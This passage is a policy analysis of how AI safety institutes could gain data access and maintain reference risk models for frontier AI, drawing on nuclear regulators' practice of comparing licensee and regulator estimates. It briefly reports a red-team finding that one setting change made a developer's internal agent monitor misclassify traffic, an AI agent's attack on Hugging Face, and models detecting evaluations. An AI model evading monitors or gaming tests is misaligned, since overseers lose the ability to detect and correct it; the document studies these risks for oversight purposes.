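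Keeping the data may be harder than getting it. Article 78 of the Act, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and to delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. If the Office obtains six months of misuse logs to check one provider's safeguards and calculates that 25 percent of attackers get through, it may have to delete the logs when the case closes. It could perhaps keep the 25 percent figure, but nobody could recalculate it later, whereas analysts can recalculate a SPAR result.

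The Office might avoid this problem by naming the maintenance of a risk model as a purpose from the start, since it must state its purpose and reasons when it requests access under Article 92. But a provider could then argue that a standing model is not strictly necessary. Requesting new figures every year would be legally safer, though more work for both sides.

The Commission also has to protect business secrets, so the public would probably see totals and ranges rather than a named company's inputs. Once it has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require the company to describe each redacted item without revealing it. It can also disclose confidential information if an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the company at least a week to object. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality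 arrangement with it. The British and American institutes are not regulators, so they might not qualify.

The NRC protects individual plants by publishing averages for the whole industry. This works less well for frontier AI because there are few developers. If only two companies sell models of a certain strength, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

### American agreements and the NSA's threshold

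President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It instructs several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

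The order would therefore yield capability results for cyberattacks. It does not provide for collecting usage figures, misuse logs or data on biological risks, so a modeller would have to get these from the developer by agreement or use substitutes.

A White House official said in August that the framework for this access had been ready by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In early November, the government had still not published the framework and was refusing to release information about it (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The order calls for confidentiality, "use, and nondisclosure requirements", but leaves the details to the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may keep a company's results for a standing risk model. The agencies may share their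 assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign governments.

Secrecy also makes the threshold less useful, because a modeller who doesn't know what it stands for can't turn it into an upper limit on harm. Someone without a security clearance would learn at most that an AI model was above or below an unknown level. The NSA could put the level into a classified reference model, but then it might have to classify the result too.

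The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, with candidates including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security engineering centre that MITRE runs. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on money from the developers. This would also make them well suited to keeping a classified reference model, much as the Idaho laboratory keeps the SPAR models for the NRC.

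The US centre for testing AI has separate access to developers' models through voluntary agreements. Hurel and colleagues mention that it has tested models before release under such agreements. This testing can produce unclassified capability results, and safeguard results where a developer agrees to safeguard tests. But the executive order gives the centre's parent agency, NIST, only a consultative role in the classified work, so the centre cannot count on getting the NSA's results. An American reference model could easily end up split, with the secret cyber results at the NSA and everything else at the centre.

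Although access is voluntary, companies may not feel entirely free to refuse it. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Such pressure might get a developer to hand over a model for testing, but it doesn't give a modeller a dependable right to the same data next year.

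Incident data may become easier to get. On October 9 a White House task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). These reports would help modellers assess internal deployment, which few other sources cover, if the agency receiving them lets modellers use them. The summaries required by California's SB 53 would help less, because they contain conclusions rather than raw data.

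### Britain's voluntary access

The UK institute has no legal right to see a model, but Hurel and colleagues count 30 that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. Its access can yield tests of safeguards, as well as capability results obtained with better elicitation than an ordinary customer could manage. That access does not necessarily include usage figures or misuse logs, because an evaluator can test a model without seeing the company's customer data.

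A voluntary arrangement offers the institute little protection, as it found out in September 2026. On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official explaining that "they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

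Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The White House then changed its mind, and The Telegraph reported on October 11 that developers could again give the institute early access. The British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security measures and international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but the companies still decide whether to share a model, and Washington could make the same request again.

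A gap of this kind would leave a British reference model without a current capability result when a new AI model came out. The institute could test the released product as an ordinary customer, or extrapolate from earlier AI models and widen the range of its estimate. Extrapolation is risky because the AI models that matter most are the ones that depart from the trend.

Late access can be nearly as harmful as no access. The UK institute's early plan had three tiers of testing: automated tests that took one to two weeks including the report, partly manual tests that took another one to two weeks, and deeper tests that could take several weeks. If American agencies used their full 30 days first and the company released the model ten days later, the institute would have time for the automated tests and perhaps some of the manual ones. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from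 automated tests alone.

Whether the institute can reuse or publish results depends on what each developer has agreed to. A developer that dislikes how the institute uses its results can be less helpful next time. The British and American institutes set a precedent for sharing between governments in 2024, when they signed a memorandum of understanding and began joint testing. To maintain a reference model, the institute would need agreements, ideally negotiated in advance, that let it retain results, use them in later risk estimates and pass them to named partners.

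### What embedded assessors can see

Outside testing reveals little about a developer's own use of AI, such as whether its internal agents can evade monitoring. The best source of this information is an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get about the same access as an employee who does similar work, usually at the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments.

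In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic and made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know the company's infrastructure. A reference model of harm by internal agents would need the probability that monitoring misses a harmful run, which an institute could hardly estimate without this kind of access.

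The second assessment shows that working inside a company does not guarantee good data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the AI model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

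The two companies have since agreed to broader arrangements. Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

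No public body appears to have as much access as METR's staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners usually work for the government. So do most of the inspectors that Charnock and colleagues cite as precedents, including those from the European Central Bank and those who inspect food and nuclear plants. The European Commission could demand employee-level access under its July regulation, though only for a specific evaluation, while the British and American institutes would have to ask for it.

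A safety institute would therefore mostly get these inputs second-hand from published reports, which may have as many redactions as METR's report on Anthropic's research pace. It could use the assessors' conclusions as expert judgements with wide ranges, but it could not rerun the analysis with different assumptions. Assessors bound by a confidentiality agreement could not share the underlying data without the developer's consent.

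Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, in which evaluators state whether any redactions affect the conclusions. They also recommend that evaluators report particularly serious or unresolved problems to a government body when other safeguards fail. For a reference model, a routine channel would be more useful than an emergency one. The simplest such channel would be a clause letting embedded assessors send a public body an agreed set of figures every quarter, such as the number of agent runs and the share that monitors flagged.

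### Developers' reasons for limits, and ways around them

Developers worry about trade secrets. An evaluator working inside a company might overhear how its engineers improve a model and later take a job with a competitor. Even aggregate figures can be sensitive, since a rival would like to know how many customers a company has and how often its safeguards fail.

Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before working for a competitor. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. In the EU, before appointing an outside expert to evaluate models on its behalf, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. Such rules could be awkward in a small field. SecureBio, for example, belongs to the consortium that will build the Office's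 CBRN risk models, and has also tested AI models with their safeguards removed.

Outside access also creates security risks. Remote testers need login details, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy a model's weights or remove its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had support from Google, list seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including model theft and accidental exposure. They considered only private evaluators, but most of these risks apply to a government as well. A safety institute that collected information on every developer's weak points would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

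The usual remedy is to keep the sensitive material where it is. In American patent cases, experts may read a company's source code only on its own secured computers, where someone logs each inspection and nobody may take copies away. Researchers who use sensitive health records work in closed environments, and whatever they take out is screened first. An institute could treat misuse logs the same way. A risk model needs only the share of dangerous requests that got through, not the conversations themselves, so the institute's analysts would calculate that share on the company's computers and take away only the result and its error range.

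Some information is also hazardous in itself. A detailed model of a biological attack would show an attacker which step holds most people back and how much a particular AI helps with it. A list of methods that defeat a company's safeguards would also help an attacker. An institute can publish the total and general structure of such a model and restrict the individual steps to people with clearance. A government can often protect this information better than a private evaluator, because it already has rules and buildings for keeping secrets.

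Developers also worry that records of an assessment could end up in court, as happened when a federal judge ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that only companies that cooperate with voluntary assessments face this risk. They suggest that evaluators notify the developer of any legal demand for the records and seek confidential treatment. They also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would not be worth it for a reference model, because companies would be most likely to withdraw when the results were unfavourable.

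Hurel and colleagues base their proposed controls on established security principles, two of which conflict with keeping a standing model. Data minimisation means collecting no more than the current task requires, and time-bound access means permission expires. A reference model needs the same figures every year, in a form that a later analyst can check. As a workable compromise, the institute could delete the raw data after a fixed period but keep each rate, its range, its date and a description of how the analysts calculated it. The developer would keep the original records for a few years so that the institute could recalculate any disputed rate.

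## Comparing the reference result with the developer's figure

Once an institute has a reference model and inputs for it, its result will usually differ from the developer's. The difference may come from definitions, evidence or judgement, and the institute has to find out which before it can say that the developer has underestimated a risk. It can do this in six steps:

1. Put both figures on the same scenario, period, population and safeguards.
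2. Compare the added risk as well as the total.
3. Find which risk factors cause the gap.
4. Test whether the gap changes a decision.
5. Put the differences to the developer.
6. Record what the two sides settled and what they did not.

### Putting both figures on the same terms

In the invented ransomware scenario, the reference model gives an expected harm of $12.9 million a year when attackers have unrestricted use of a new AI model. Suppose the developer has reported $1.16 million for the same scenario. The institute's figure is 11 times higher, but the developer counted only the first six months after release and only American victims, while the institute counted a full year and victims everywhere. If 40 percent of the victims are American and the attacks are spread evenly over the year, the developer's figure becomes $1.16 million × 2 ÷ 0.4, or $5.8 million. The totals now differ by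 a factor of 2.2, although neither side has changed its mind about anything. (The even spread is also an assumption, and a doubtful one if criminals take months to adopt a new tool.)

Both sides agree that the baseline harm, without AI, is $4 million a year. The AI model therefore adds $8.9 million in the institute's estimate and $1.8 million in the developer's, a factor of 4.9. The totals differ by a smaller factor because both include the same baseline, much as equal core damage frequencies hid a ninefold disagreement in the earlier example of a broken diesel generator. Added harm is also very sensitive to the baseline. If the developer had used a baseline of $5 million with the same total, its added harm would have been $0.8 million.

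The institute should first compare the figures without safeguards, because a developer's safeguards are a separate source of disagreement. Suppose the institute expects 25 percent of attackers to get past them and the developer expects 5 percent. If the attackers who fail have no other AI to use, the added harm is $2.2 million in the institute's estimate and $90,000 in the developer's, which widens the gap to a factor of about 25. An analyst who saw only those two numbers could not tell how much of the gap came from assumptions about safeguards and how much from assumptions about criminals.

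### Finding the cause of the gap

The developer's $5.8 million comes from four risk factors, which the institute can set beside its own:

| Risk factor | Reference model | Developer | Ratio | Share of the gap in totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 130 | 110 | 1.18 | 21% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 15 | 11 | 1.36 | 39% |
| Chance of success | 3% | 2.4% | 1.25 | 28% |
| Harm per success | $220,000 | $200,000 | 1.10 | 12% |
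| Expected harm per year | $12.9 million | $5.8 million | 2.2 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms to divide up the gap, as in the earlier table. With logarithms, each factor's share is the same whichever model is the starting point, provided that both models multiply the same factors. Swapping one value at a time would be simpler, but the result would depend on the starting point. Putting the institute's 15 attempts into the developer's model raises the total by $2.1 million, while putting the developer's 11 into the reference model lowers it by $3.4 million. If the developer had estimated only a total number of attacks, the institute would have to combine actors and attempts into one item, which would account for 60 percent of the gap.

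The largest difference is in attempts per actor. The two sides may define an attempt differently. If their definitions match, the best evidence would be a count of how often criminal groups that use AI attack. Investigators could get this count from servers seized by police, firms that help victims recover, and the developer's misuse logs.

The count can be small. Twenty groups would make about 220 attempts in a year if the developer is right and 300 if the institute is right. If the attempts are independent, chance would usually move either total by only 15 or 20. Whether the twenty groups are typical matters more, since the ones that get caught may be unusually careless or unusually busy. Before a model is released, the institute would have to use counts for the previous one.

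Some of the disagreement over the chance of success could come from how each side tested the AI model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt, and that results are hard to compare because capability tests have no technical standards. The institute and the developer could each run the other's version of the test. If the scores then match, the remaining difference must come from how each side translates a score into a chance of success.

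### Testing whether the gap changes a decision

Suppose the government wants extra safeguards whenever an AI model adds more than $5 million a year to expected harm in this scenario. The institute's figure of $8.9 million is over that limit and the developer's $1.8 million is under it, so the decision depends on which figure the government uses. With a limit of $1 million or $10 million, both figures would lead to the same decision, and the disagreement could be resolved later.

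The institute can also test which concessions would change its answer. If it accepted the developer's 11 attempts, its estimate of added harm would fall to $5.4 million, still over the $5 million limit. If it also accepted any one of the developer's other three values, the estimate would fall below the limit. No single concession is enough, so the institute should investigate at least two factors before expecting to resolve the dispute.

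It should then send the developer the whole table, with the reason for each of its own values and a deadline for a reply. A developer can respond much more usefully to a question about why it expects only 11 attempts per group than to a complaint that its total is too low.

Suppose the developer replies with counts from its logs, and the two sides settle on 13 attempts. The institute's estimate of added harm falls to $7.2 million and the developer's rises to $2.9 million. The estimates then differ by a factor of 2.5 but are still on opposite sides of the limit. The record should list 13 attempts as settled, with the evidence. It should list the other three factors as open, with each side's value and what would decide between them. It should also keep the original figures, because otherwise someone may later mistake a negotiated number for two independent estimates that matched.

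### How the NRC handles contested findings

The NRC follows a similar procedure when it expects to rate an inspection finding above green. Its *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2024) covers both the rating and any enforcement action. A review panel considers the staff's risk estimate, and the NRC then sends the licensee a preliminary rating with the calculation and assumptions behind it.

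The licensee can then ask for a regulatory conference, which the public may watch, or reply in writing. If it does neither within 40 days, it loses its right to appeal. The discussion is mainly about how serious the fault was, not what caused it. The NRC considers the licensee's response and then issues a final rating. In 2008, the operator of the Cooper plant in Nebraska replied in writing after the NRC estimated that a loose electrical connection on a diesel generator added 2.99e-6 a year to core damage frequency, which counts as a white finding.

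In May 2026 the NRC added an optional step, the "choice call", before the preliminary rating. According to Morgan Lewis, staff can now ask the licensee at that point whether it wants to provide more information. If the licensee declines, the NRC can go straight to the final rating; otherwise the process continues as before. A safety institute could use the same shortcut when a developer doesn't want to argue, though the record would then contain only the institute's side.

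### The fuel leak at V.C. Summer

One finding that went through the full process concerned a diesel generator at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. In November 2022, a fuel pipe began to leak during a 24-hour test of the generator. Operators stopped the engine after about six hours and found a crack 140 degrees around the pipe. Fuel pipes on the plant's two emergency generators had cracked several times since 2003, and the NRC held that the licensee, Dominion Energy, should have found the underlying weakness.

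The NRC (2023) sent Dominion a preliminary rating of yellow on October 4. An NRC analyst had used the plant's SPAR model to estimate that the fault added 2.92e-5 a year to core damage frequency, which is within the yellow range of 1e-5 to 1e-4. Nearly all of the increase came from fires that would also cut off the plant's normal power supply.

The analyst then checked whether other assumptions would change the colour. Leaving out the plant's portable emergency equipment raised the estimate slightly, to 3.17e-5. Doubling the chance that operators would fail to connect a backup power line roughly doubled the estimate, to 5.81e-5. Both results were still yellow.

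Another check used several of Dominion's values in SPAR. Dominion put the backup line's failure probability at 7.4 percent, compared with the NRC's 4.4 percent. It put the probability that operators would fail to control a steam-driven pump after its batteries ran out at 1.6 percent, compared with the NRC's 30 percent. Together with a few other changes, these values raised the estimate to 3.60e-5, so they did not support a lower rating. Dominion's preliminary estimate was also in the lower part of the yellow range, so there was little gap to explain at this stage.

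By the end of October, Dominion's estimate had fallen to 5.49e-6, which is white. *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* (Carr, 2023) gave the NRC a new analysis by Jensen Hughes, a consultancy. The most important change was to include portable pumps and generators the plant had acquired after the Fukushima accident. The NRC had already included such equipment but found it made little difference, because in the main accident sequences the steam-driven pump failed early and the core would be damaged before crews could set it up.

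The consultants answered this with simulations. If the diesel ran for six hours before it failed, the reactor fuel would be giving off much less heat by then. Crews would have about 5.5 hours to get cooling water flowing again and would need about 2.5.

The two analyses divide the added risk by its cause:

| Cause of the accident | NRC, using SPAR | Dominion |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 28.0 | 2.2 |
| Earthquake | 0.04 | 2.5 |
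| Internal failures and flooding | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| High winds and tornadoes | 0.5 | not listed separately |
| Total added core damage events per million reactor-years | 29.2 | 5.5 |

The NRC's total is 5.3 times Dominion's. Its fire figure is higher by more than the gap between the totals, but its earthquake figure is lower. Dominion's earthquake figure is more than 50 times the NRC's, perhaps partly because the consultants had added the portable equipment only to the fire model. A reader who compared only the totals would miss this possible weakness in SPAR. The NRC also counted 162 days of exposure to the fault and Dominion 169, but that would change the result by only about 4 percent.

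The rating depended on the fire estimate. Replacing only the NRC's fire figure with Dominion's would lower the NRC's total to about 3.4e-6, well inside the white range, whereas replacing only the earthquake figure would leave the total in the yellow range.

The two sides met on November 13 for a two-hour conference (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2023). The NRC's *2023 Reactor Actions* records a final white finding and a notice of violation on December 21, eleven weeks after the preliminary rating.

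The NRC (2023) explained that Dominion had provided new information, including an analysis showing that the diesel could run for six hours. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the NRC's own calculation had already assumed that it would run for at least nine. The six hours probably mattered because they gave crews time to set up the portable equipment. The NRC did not include a revised figure in its announcement, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Dominion's analysis it had accepted. A safety institute should publish the revised estimate as well as the revised conclusion.

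Dominion's analysis was openly one-sided. Its scope included refinements "to reduce the calculated conditional increase in risk". For example, the consultants inspected the turbine building and removed fires that could not have reached the equipment in question. Each correction may be right, but a company that looks only for errors that raise its estimate will underestimate the risk. The changes also applied only to this case and did not update the plant's standing fire model. An institute should therefore ask a developer to keep its corrections in later estimates, including those where they are less convenient. It should also spend some of its own time looking for errors that make the developer's estimate too low.

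### When the models have different structures

Swapping inputs works only if both models contain the same steps. The two models had different steps in a 2005 dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where air was trapped in pipes that carry water back to the pumps after a leak. The NRC's analysis gave the fault a yellow rating, while the licensee's gave 7.0e-6 a year, which corresponds to white. The Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station's *Significance Determination of Containment Sump Air Entrainment* compares the two sides' assumptions.

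The NRC assumed that the air would disable both the high-pressure pumps and the sprays that cool the containment building, but that operators might recover them by venting the pipes. It put the chance of operators failing to do so at 24 percent. Based on laboratory tests the licensee had commissioned, its engineers assumed that the sprays would keep working and that the high-pressure pumps would fail only after small leaks. They did not count on venting and instead assumed that operators could lower the reactor's pressure and use other pumps.

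Each model thus included a way of saving the core that the other left out. The analysts could not have reconciled the models by exchanging numbers, so they had to compare the event trees first. The same could happen with AI if, for example, a developer's model included a step in which its staff notice an attacker's account and close it, while the institute's model assumed that nobody would intervene.

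### Agreement from shared sources

The opposite problem arises when a comparison finds no gap because both sides used the same sources. In the V.C. Summer case, both analyses took failure rates for portable equipment from the same industry report. Dominion's consultants used it because NRC staff had recommended it. The consultants also took data on common-cause failures from the Idaho laboratory that builds the SPAR models. Using the best available data is sensible, but if the industry report overstates the reliability of portable pumps, both risk estimates will be too low and comparing them will not reveal the error.

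An AI developer and an institute could easily share a benchmark in the same way. Suppose both estimate attackers' chance of success from the same set of hacking tasks, and the tasks don't test a skill that makes real attacks twice as likely to succeed. Both totals would then be half what they should be, but the ratio between them would still be 2.2.

Shared errors also make estimates look more reliable than they are. If two estimates are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only as precise as about 1.1 independent estimates (2 divided by 1.8). But they will typically differ by less than half as much as independent estimates would. An official who treats close agreement as a sign of accuracy will therefore be most confident when the second estimate adds almost no information.

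The small pool of experts and contractors is another likely source of shared error. If the same person advises both sides that ransomware groups are short of staff, both will assume few attempts.

Blind estimates prevent the institute and the developer from copying each other. The two would first agree on the scenario and definitions. Each would then write down its values and give a dated copy to a third party before seeing the other's. The institute's experts should not see the developer's figure either, since people tend to adjust towards a number they have just been shown. Blinding is easier for an institute that draws its curves before a new AI model comes out, because it has then committed to most of its answer before the developer publishes anything. The NRC's analyst discussed the V.C. Summer estimate with Dominion while still preparing it, which is a good way to catch mistakes but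 makes the early agreement weaker evidence.

Blinding doesn't prevent both sides from independently choosing the same sources, so the institute also needs some separate data. It could estimate attempts from insurance claims if the developer uses its own logs, and measure capability with tests the developer has never seen. If there are enough experts for two panels, splitting them at random would at least stop one persuasive person from influencing both. Where the institute can't avoid sharing a source, it should mark that input in the comparison and not count agreement on it as confirmation.

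The government should also check a few factors on which it and the developer agree. Analysts tend to investigate the largest gaps, so they may miss an error that both sides have made.

### When the developer should have to prove its case

After the two sides agreed on 13 attempts, the institute estimated the added harm at $7.2 million and the developer estimated it at $2.9 million. An official who thought each estimate equally likely to be right would expect about $5 million, which is the limit, so the decision would depend on which side has to produce more evidence.

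The NRC largely puts that burden on the licensee. If the licensee doesn't respond to a preliminary rating, the NRC proceeds without a response, and Dominion got a lower rating only by submitting new analysis. This is reasonable because the licensee knows the plant best and can afford the engineering work. But the NRC had first shown its calculation, tested its assumptions, and tried some of the licensee's values.

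A safety institute should meet similar conditions before it shifts the burden to the developer: both figures should be on the same terms, the gap between them should change a decision, and the institute should have explained its own values. Even then, it should shift the burden one factor at a time. It can reasonably ask the developer to justify its claims about capability and safeguards, since the developer has the tests. It can't expect the developer to prove how many criminal groups exist, because police and intelligence agencies know more about that. If the institute's own range for added harm is $2 million to $20 million, it can't call a developer's figure of $2.9 million wrong. It could still ask for extra safeguards as a precaution, but it should present this as a choice about how much risk to accept.

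The EU AI Office could back such a demand with its legal powers, while its British counterpart could only advise ministers or, if its agreement with the developer allowed it, publish the disagreement.

Treating the government's figure as the true one would be a mistake. The institute may know less about the AI system than the developer does, and it may have filled gaps with pessimistic values. Its officials also have an incentive to overstate risk, because they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster they failed to predict than for unnecessary safeguards, while a government eager for investment may push them to understate it.

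The nuclear industry has gone further and argued that the company's model should sometimes replace the regulator's. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, in January 2017 an unnamed licensee asked the NRC to use the licensee's own PRA to rate a fault when the two models differed significantly and the licensee's was more detailed and had passed peer review. Industry representatives repeated the general complaint at a public meeting that May, asking for more realism in the risk information behind NRC decisions.

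The argument about detail has some merit, as the fire analysis at V.C. Summer later showed. But a rule like this would remove the regulator's check in exactly the cases where it had found a disagreement. Companies would also have a reason to add detail wherever it lowered the estimate. The NRC had already studied simply accepting licensees' results, and its steering committee stopped that work in 2016 because it would have compromised the agency's independence.

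The final rating at V.C. Summer suggests a better rule, because the NRC accepted specific new evidence and changed its conclusion without leaving the whole calculation to Dominion. The NRC's long-standing policy, which it clarified in 1999, is not to decide on the numerical result alone, so other evidence about safety can also count.

Always giving the government's figure precedence would also make the comparison less useful over time. The developer would be safest copying the institute's assumptions, and the two models would then agree even when both were wrong.

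## How far the results can be trusted

The institute has to test the reference model separately, because comparing it with the developer's figure does not show how accurate it is. The institute can compare predictions with real incidents, check whether its experts judge their own uncertainty well, vary the assumptions to see how much the result changes, look for harms that no scenario covers, and track how the estimates change when a new AI model appears. No quantitative model of AI risk seems to have passed all of these tests.

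### Comparing predictions with incidents

The most direct test of a reference model is a backtest, in which analysts enter only what they knew at some past date, use the model to predict the harm over the next year, and compare the prediction with what happened. SaferAI considers validation against real incidents essential but had not done it when it presented its nine cyber models.

Core damage is too rare for nuclear engineers to easily check their estimates of its frequency against past events, but they can check the failure rates of pumps and generators every year. Models of cyberattack risk could similarly be checked one risk factor at a time. This is also safer than checking only the total, because a model with twice the right number of attackers and half the right chance of success would still predict the right amount of harm.

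The data for such checks are poor. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers reveal little, mostly about attacks that worked, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues add that damage figures vary widely between sources, and that public trackers of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved.

In the invented ransomware scenario, the risk model predicts 20 successful attacks a year without AI and about 58 with it. Suppose the police count 20 in the year after a new AI model comes out. If victims report every attack, AI has made no difference. If they report one in three, the true number is about 60, close to the predicted 58. Comparing years helps if the reporting rate is steady, because a rise from 7 reports to 20 then means that attacks roughly tripled, whatever the rate is. But something other than AI may have caused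 the rise.

This problem will get worse as criminals come to use AI routinely. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to recruit people for trials to measure uplift.

### Calibrating the experts

Experts are well calibrated if, for example, the true value falls inside their 80 percent ranges about 80 percent of the time. SaferAI compared its experts' ranges with the group's average rather than with the true value, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts could be far from the true value. There were also signs of inattention, such as one expert giving the same estimate for a risk factor whichever of the five benchmark tasks the AI model could solve.

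An institute could test experts' calibration by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows, such as the number of reported attacks on hospitals last year. With 20 such questions, a well-calibrated expert's 80 percent ranges should contain about 16 of the answers. An expert whose ranges contained only 10 would almost certainly be overconfident, and the institute could widen those ranges or give them less weight.

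Such questions can only cover things that have already happened. An expert who is well calibrated on last year's ransomware may still be badly wrong about an AI model more capable than any that criminals have used. SaferAI's human experts seemed aware of this, since they gave more weight to very high values as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the language model's uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

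Experts who review a finished baseline model may also shift their own estimates towards its numbers. Murray and colleagues suggest having several experts build their own versions and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

### Factors that move together

SaferAI's models treat the risk factors as independent, except where they are linked through benchmark scores or individual experts. Jakub Krys, a SaferAI researcher, calls this a limiting assumption.

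Uncertainty in the inputs can make a large difference to the estimated harm. In the invented scenario with AI, 130 actors each make 15 attempts, each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success, and each success causes $220,000 of harm, which gives $12.9 million a year. Suppose these four values are only averages, and each true value is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its average. If all four are high, the harm is about five times as large (1.5⁴), or $65 million a year.

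| How the four factors are related | Expected harm per year | Chance of more than $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $12.9 million | 6% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | $22.9 million | 28% |
| Always high or low together | $33.0 million | 50% |
| Two are high whenever the other two are low | $7.2 million | 0% |

Each factor has the same average and range in every row, so an expert could estimate all four perfectly and the total could still be wrong by a factor of two or more. If high profits attract more criminals, the factors rise together, and a model that assumes independence underestimates the harm. If large losses make companies improve their defences, some factors fall as others rise, and the same model overestimates the harm.

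Estimating all the correlations would be a lot of work, since four factors have six pairs and, as Jackson and colleagues note, ten have 45. Krys says that SaferAI could represent the connections with copulas, functions that link separate probability distributions, but that experts would then have to estimate even more numbers and might do it badly. It would take less work to run the model with several assumed correlations, as in the table, and publish the range of results.

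### Defences that stay the same

SaferAI also assumes that defences stay the same as AI improves. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for the first few months, but the models estimate harm over a year. If better defences brought the chance of success in the invented scenario back down from 3 percent to 2, the harm added by AI would fall from $8.9 million to $4.6 million, below the $5 million limit in the earlier example.

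A Bayesian network can include defences as separate quantities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes unacceptable, and works through phishing as an example. But the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it can't show losses leading to better defences and then to smaller losses. Networks also get large quickly. An outcome with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 separate probabilities.

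Murray and colleagues found that the four main factors contributed to the uncertainty in the total to a similar degree, so better data on only one of them would not resolve that uncertainty.

### Harms that no scenario covers

A model can estimate every scenario it includes accurately and still miss most of the risk. SaferAI had to define its nine scenarios narrowly to make them easier to estimate, so adding up their estimates does not give the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime.

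People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have moved the probability of those branches to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it, and so did experienced mechanics.

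New kinds of attack are especially hard to include. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs sabotaging the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The current baseline is presumably zero, so the experts can't say that AI would double or triple it. They have to estimate an absolute number with nothing to start from. An attack that nobody has thought of is even harder to include, and Murray and colleagues accept that it would need a different kind of model.

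An institute can roughly measure how complete its set of scenarios is by counting how many of each year's real incidents fit one of them. The NRC's precursor programme began with a similar purpose. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 fits none of SaferAI's nine scenarios, because the attacker was an AI agent and the actors in all nine are people.

### When a new AI model appears

The estimate should rise when a new AI model is more dangerous than the last one, but not for unrelated reasons. SaferAI's method could miss a real increase in danger or produce a higher estimate for an unrelated reason.

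The reference model could miss a real increase in risk because its curves end at the hardest benchmark task. Two AI models that solve every task get the same estimate, even if one is far better at hacking. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper also worried that AI models can detect when they are being tested, and that developers can train them to do well on particular tests.

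A reference model could also show an increase in risk that isn't real. Once AI models solve all of a benchmark, the institute has to replace it, and the new benchmark may give different results for the same AI. In SaferAI's study, Murray and colleagues found that human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, but they could not tell whether BountyBench was more relevant to real attacks or just covered a wider range of difficulty. Before switching, an institute should run several AI models on both the old and new benchmarks and check that each AI model's risk estimate stays about the same.

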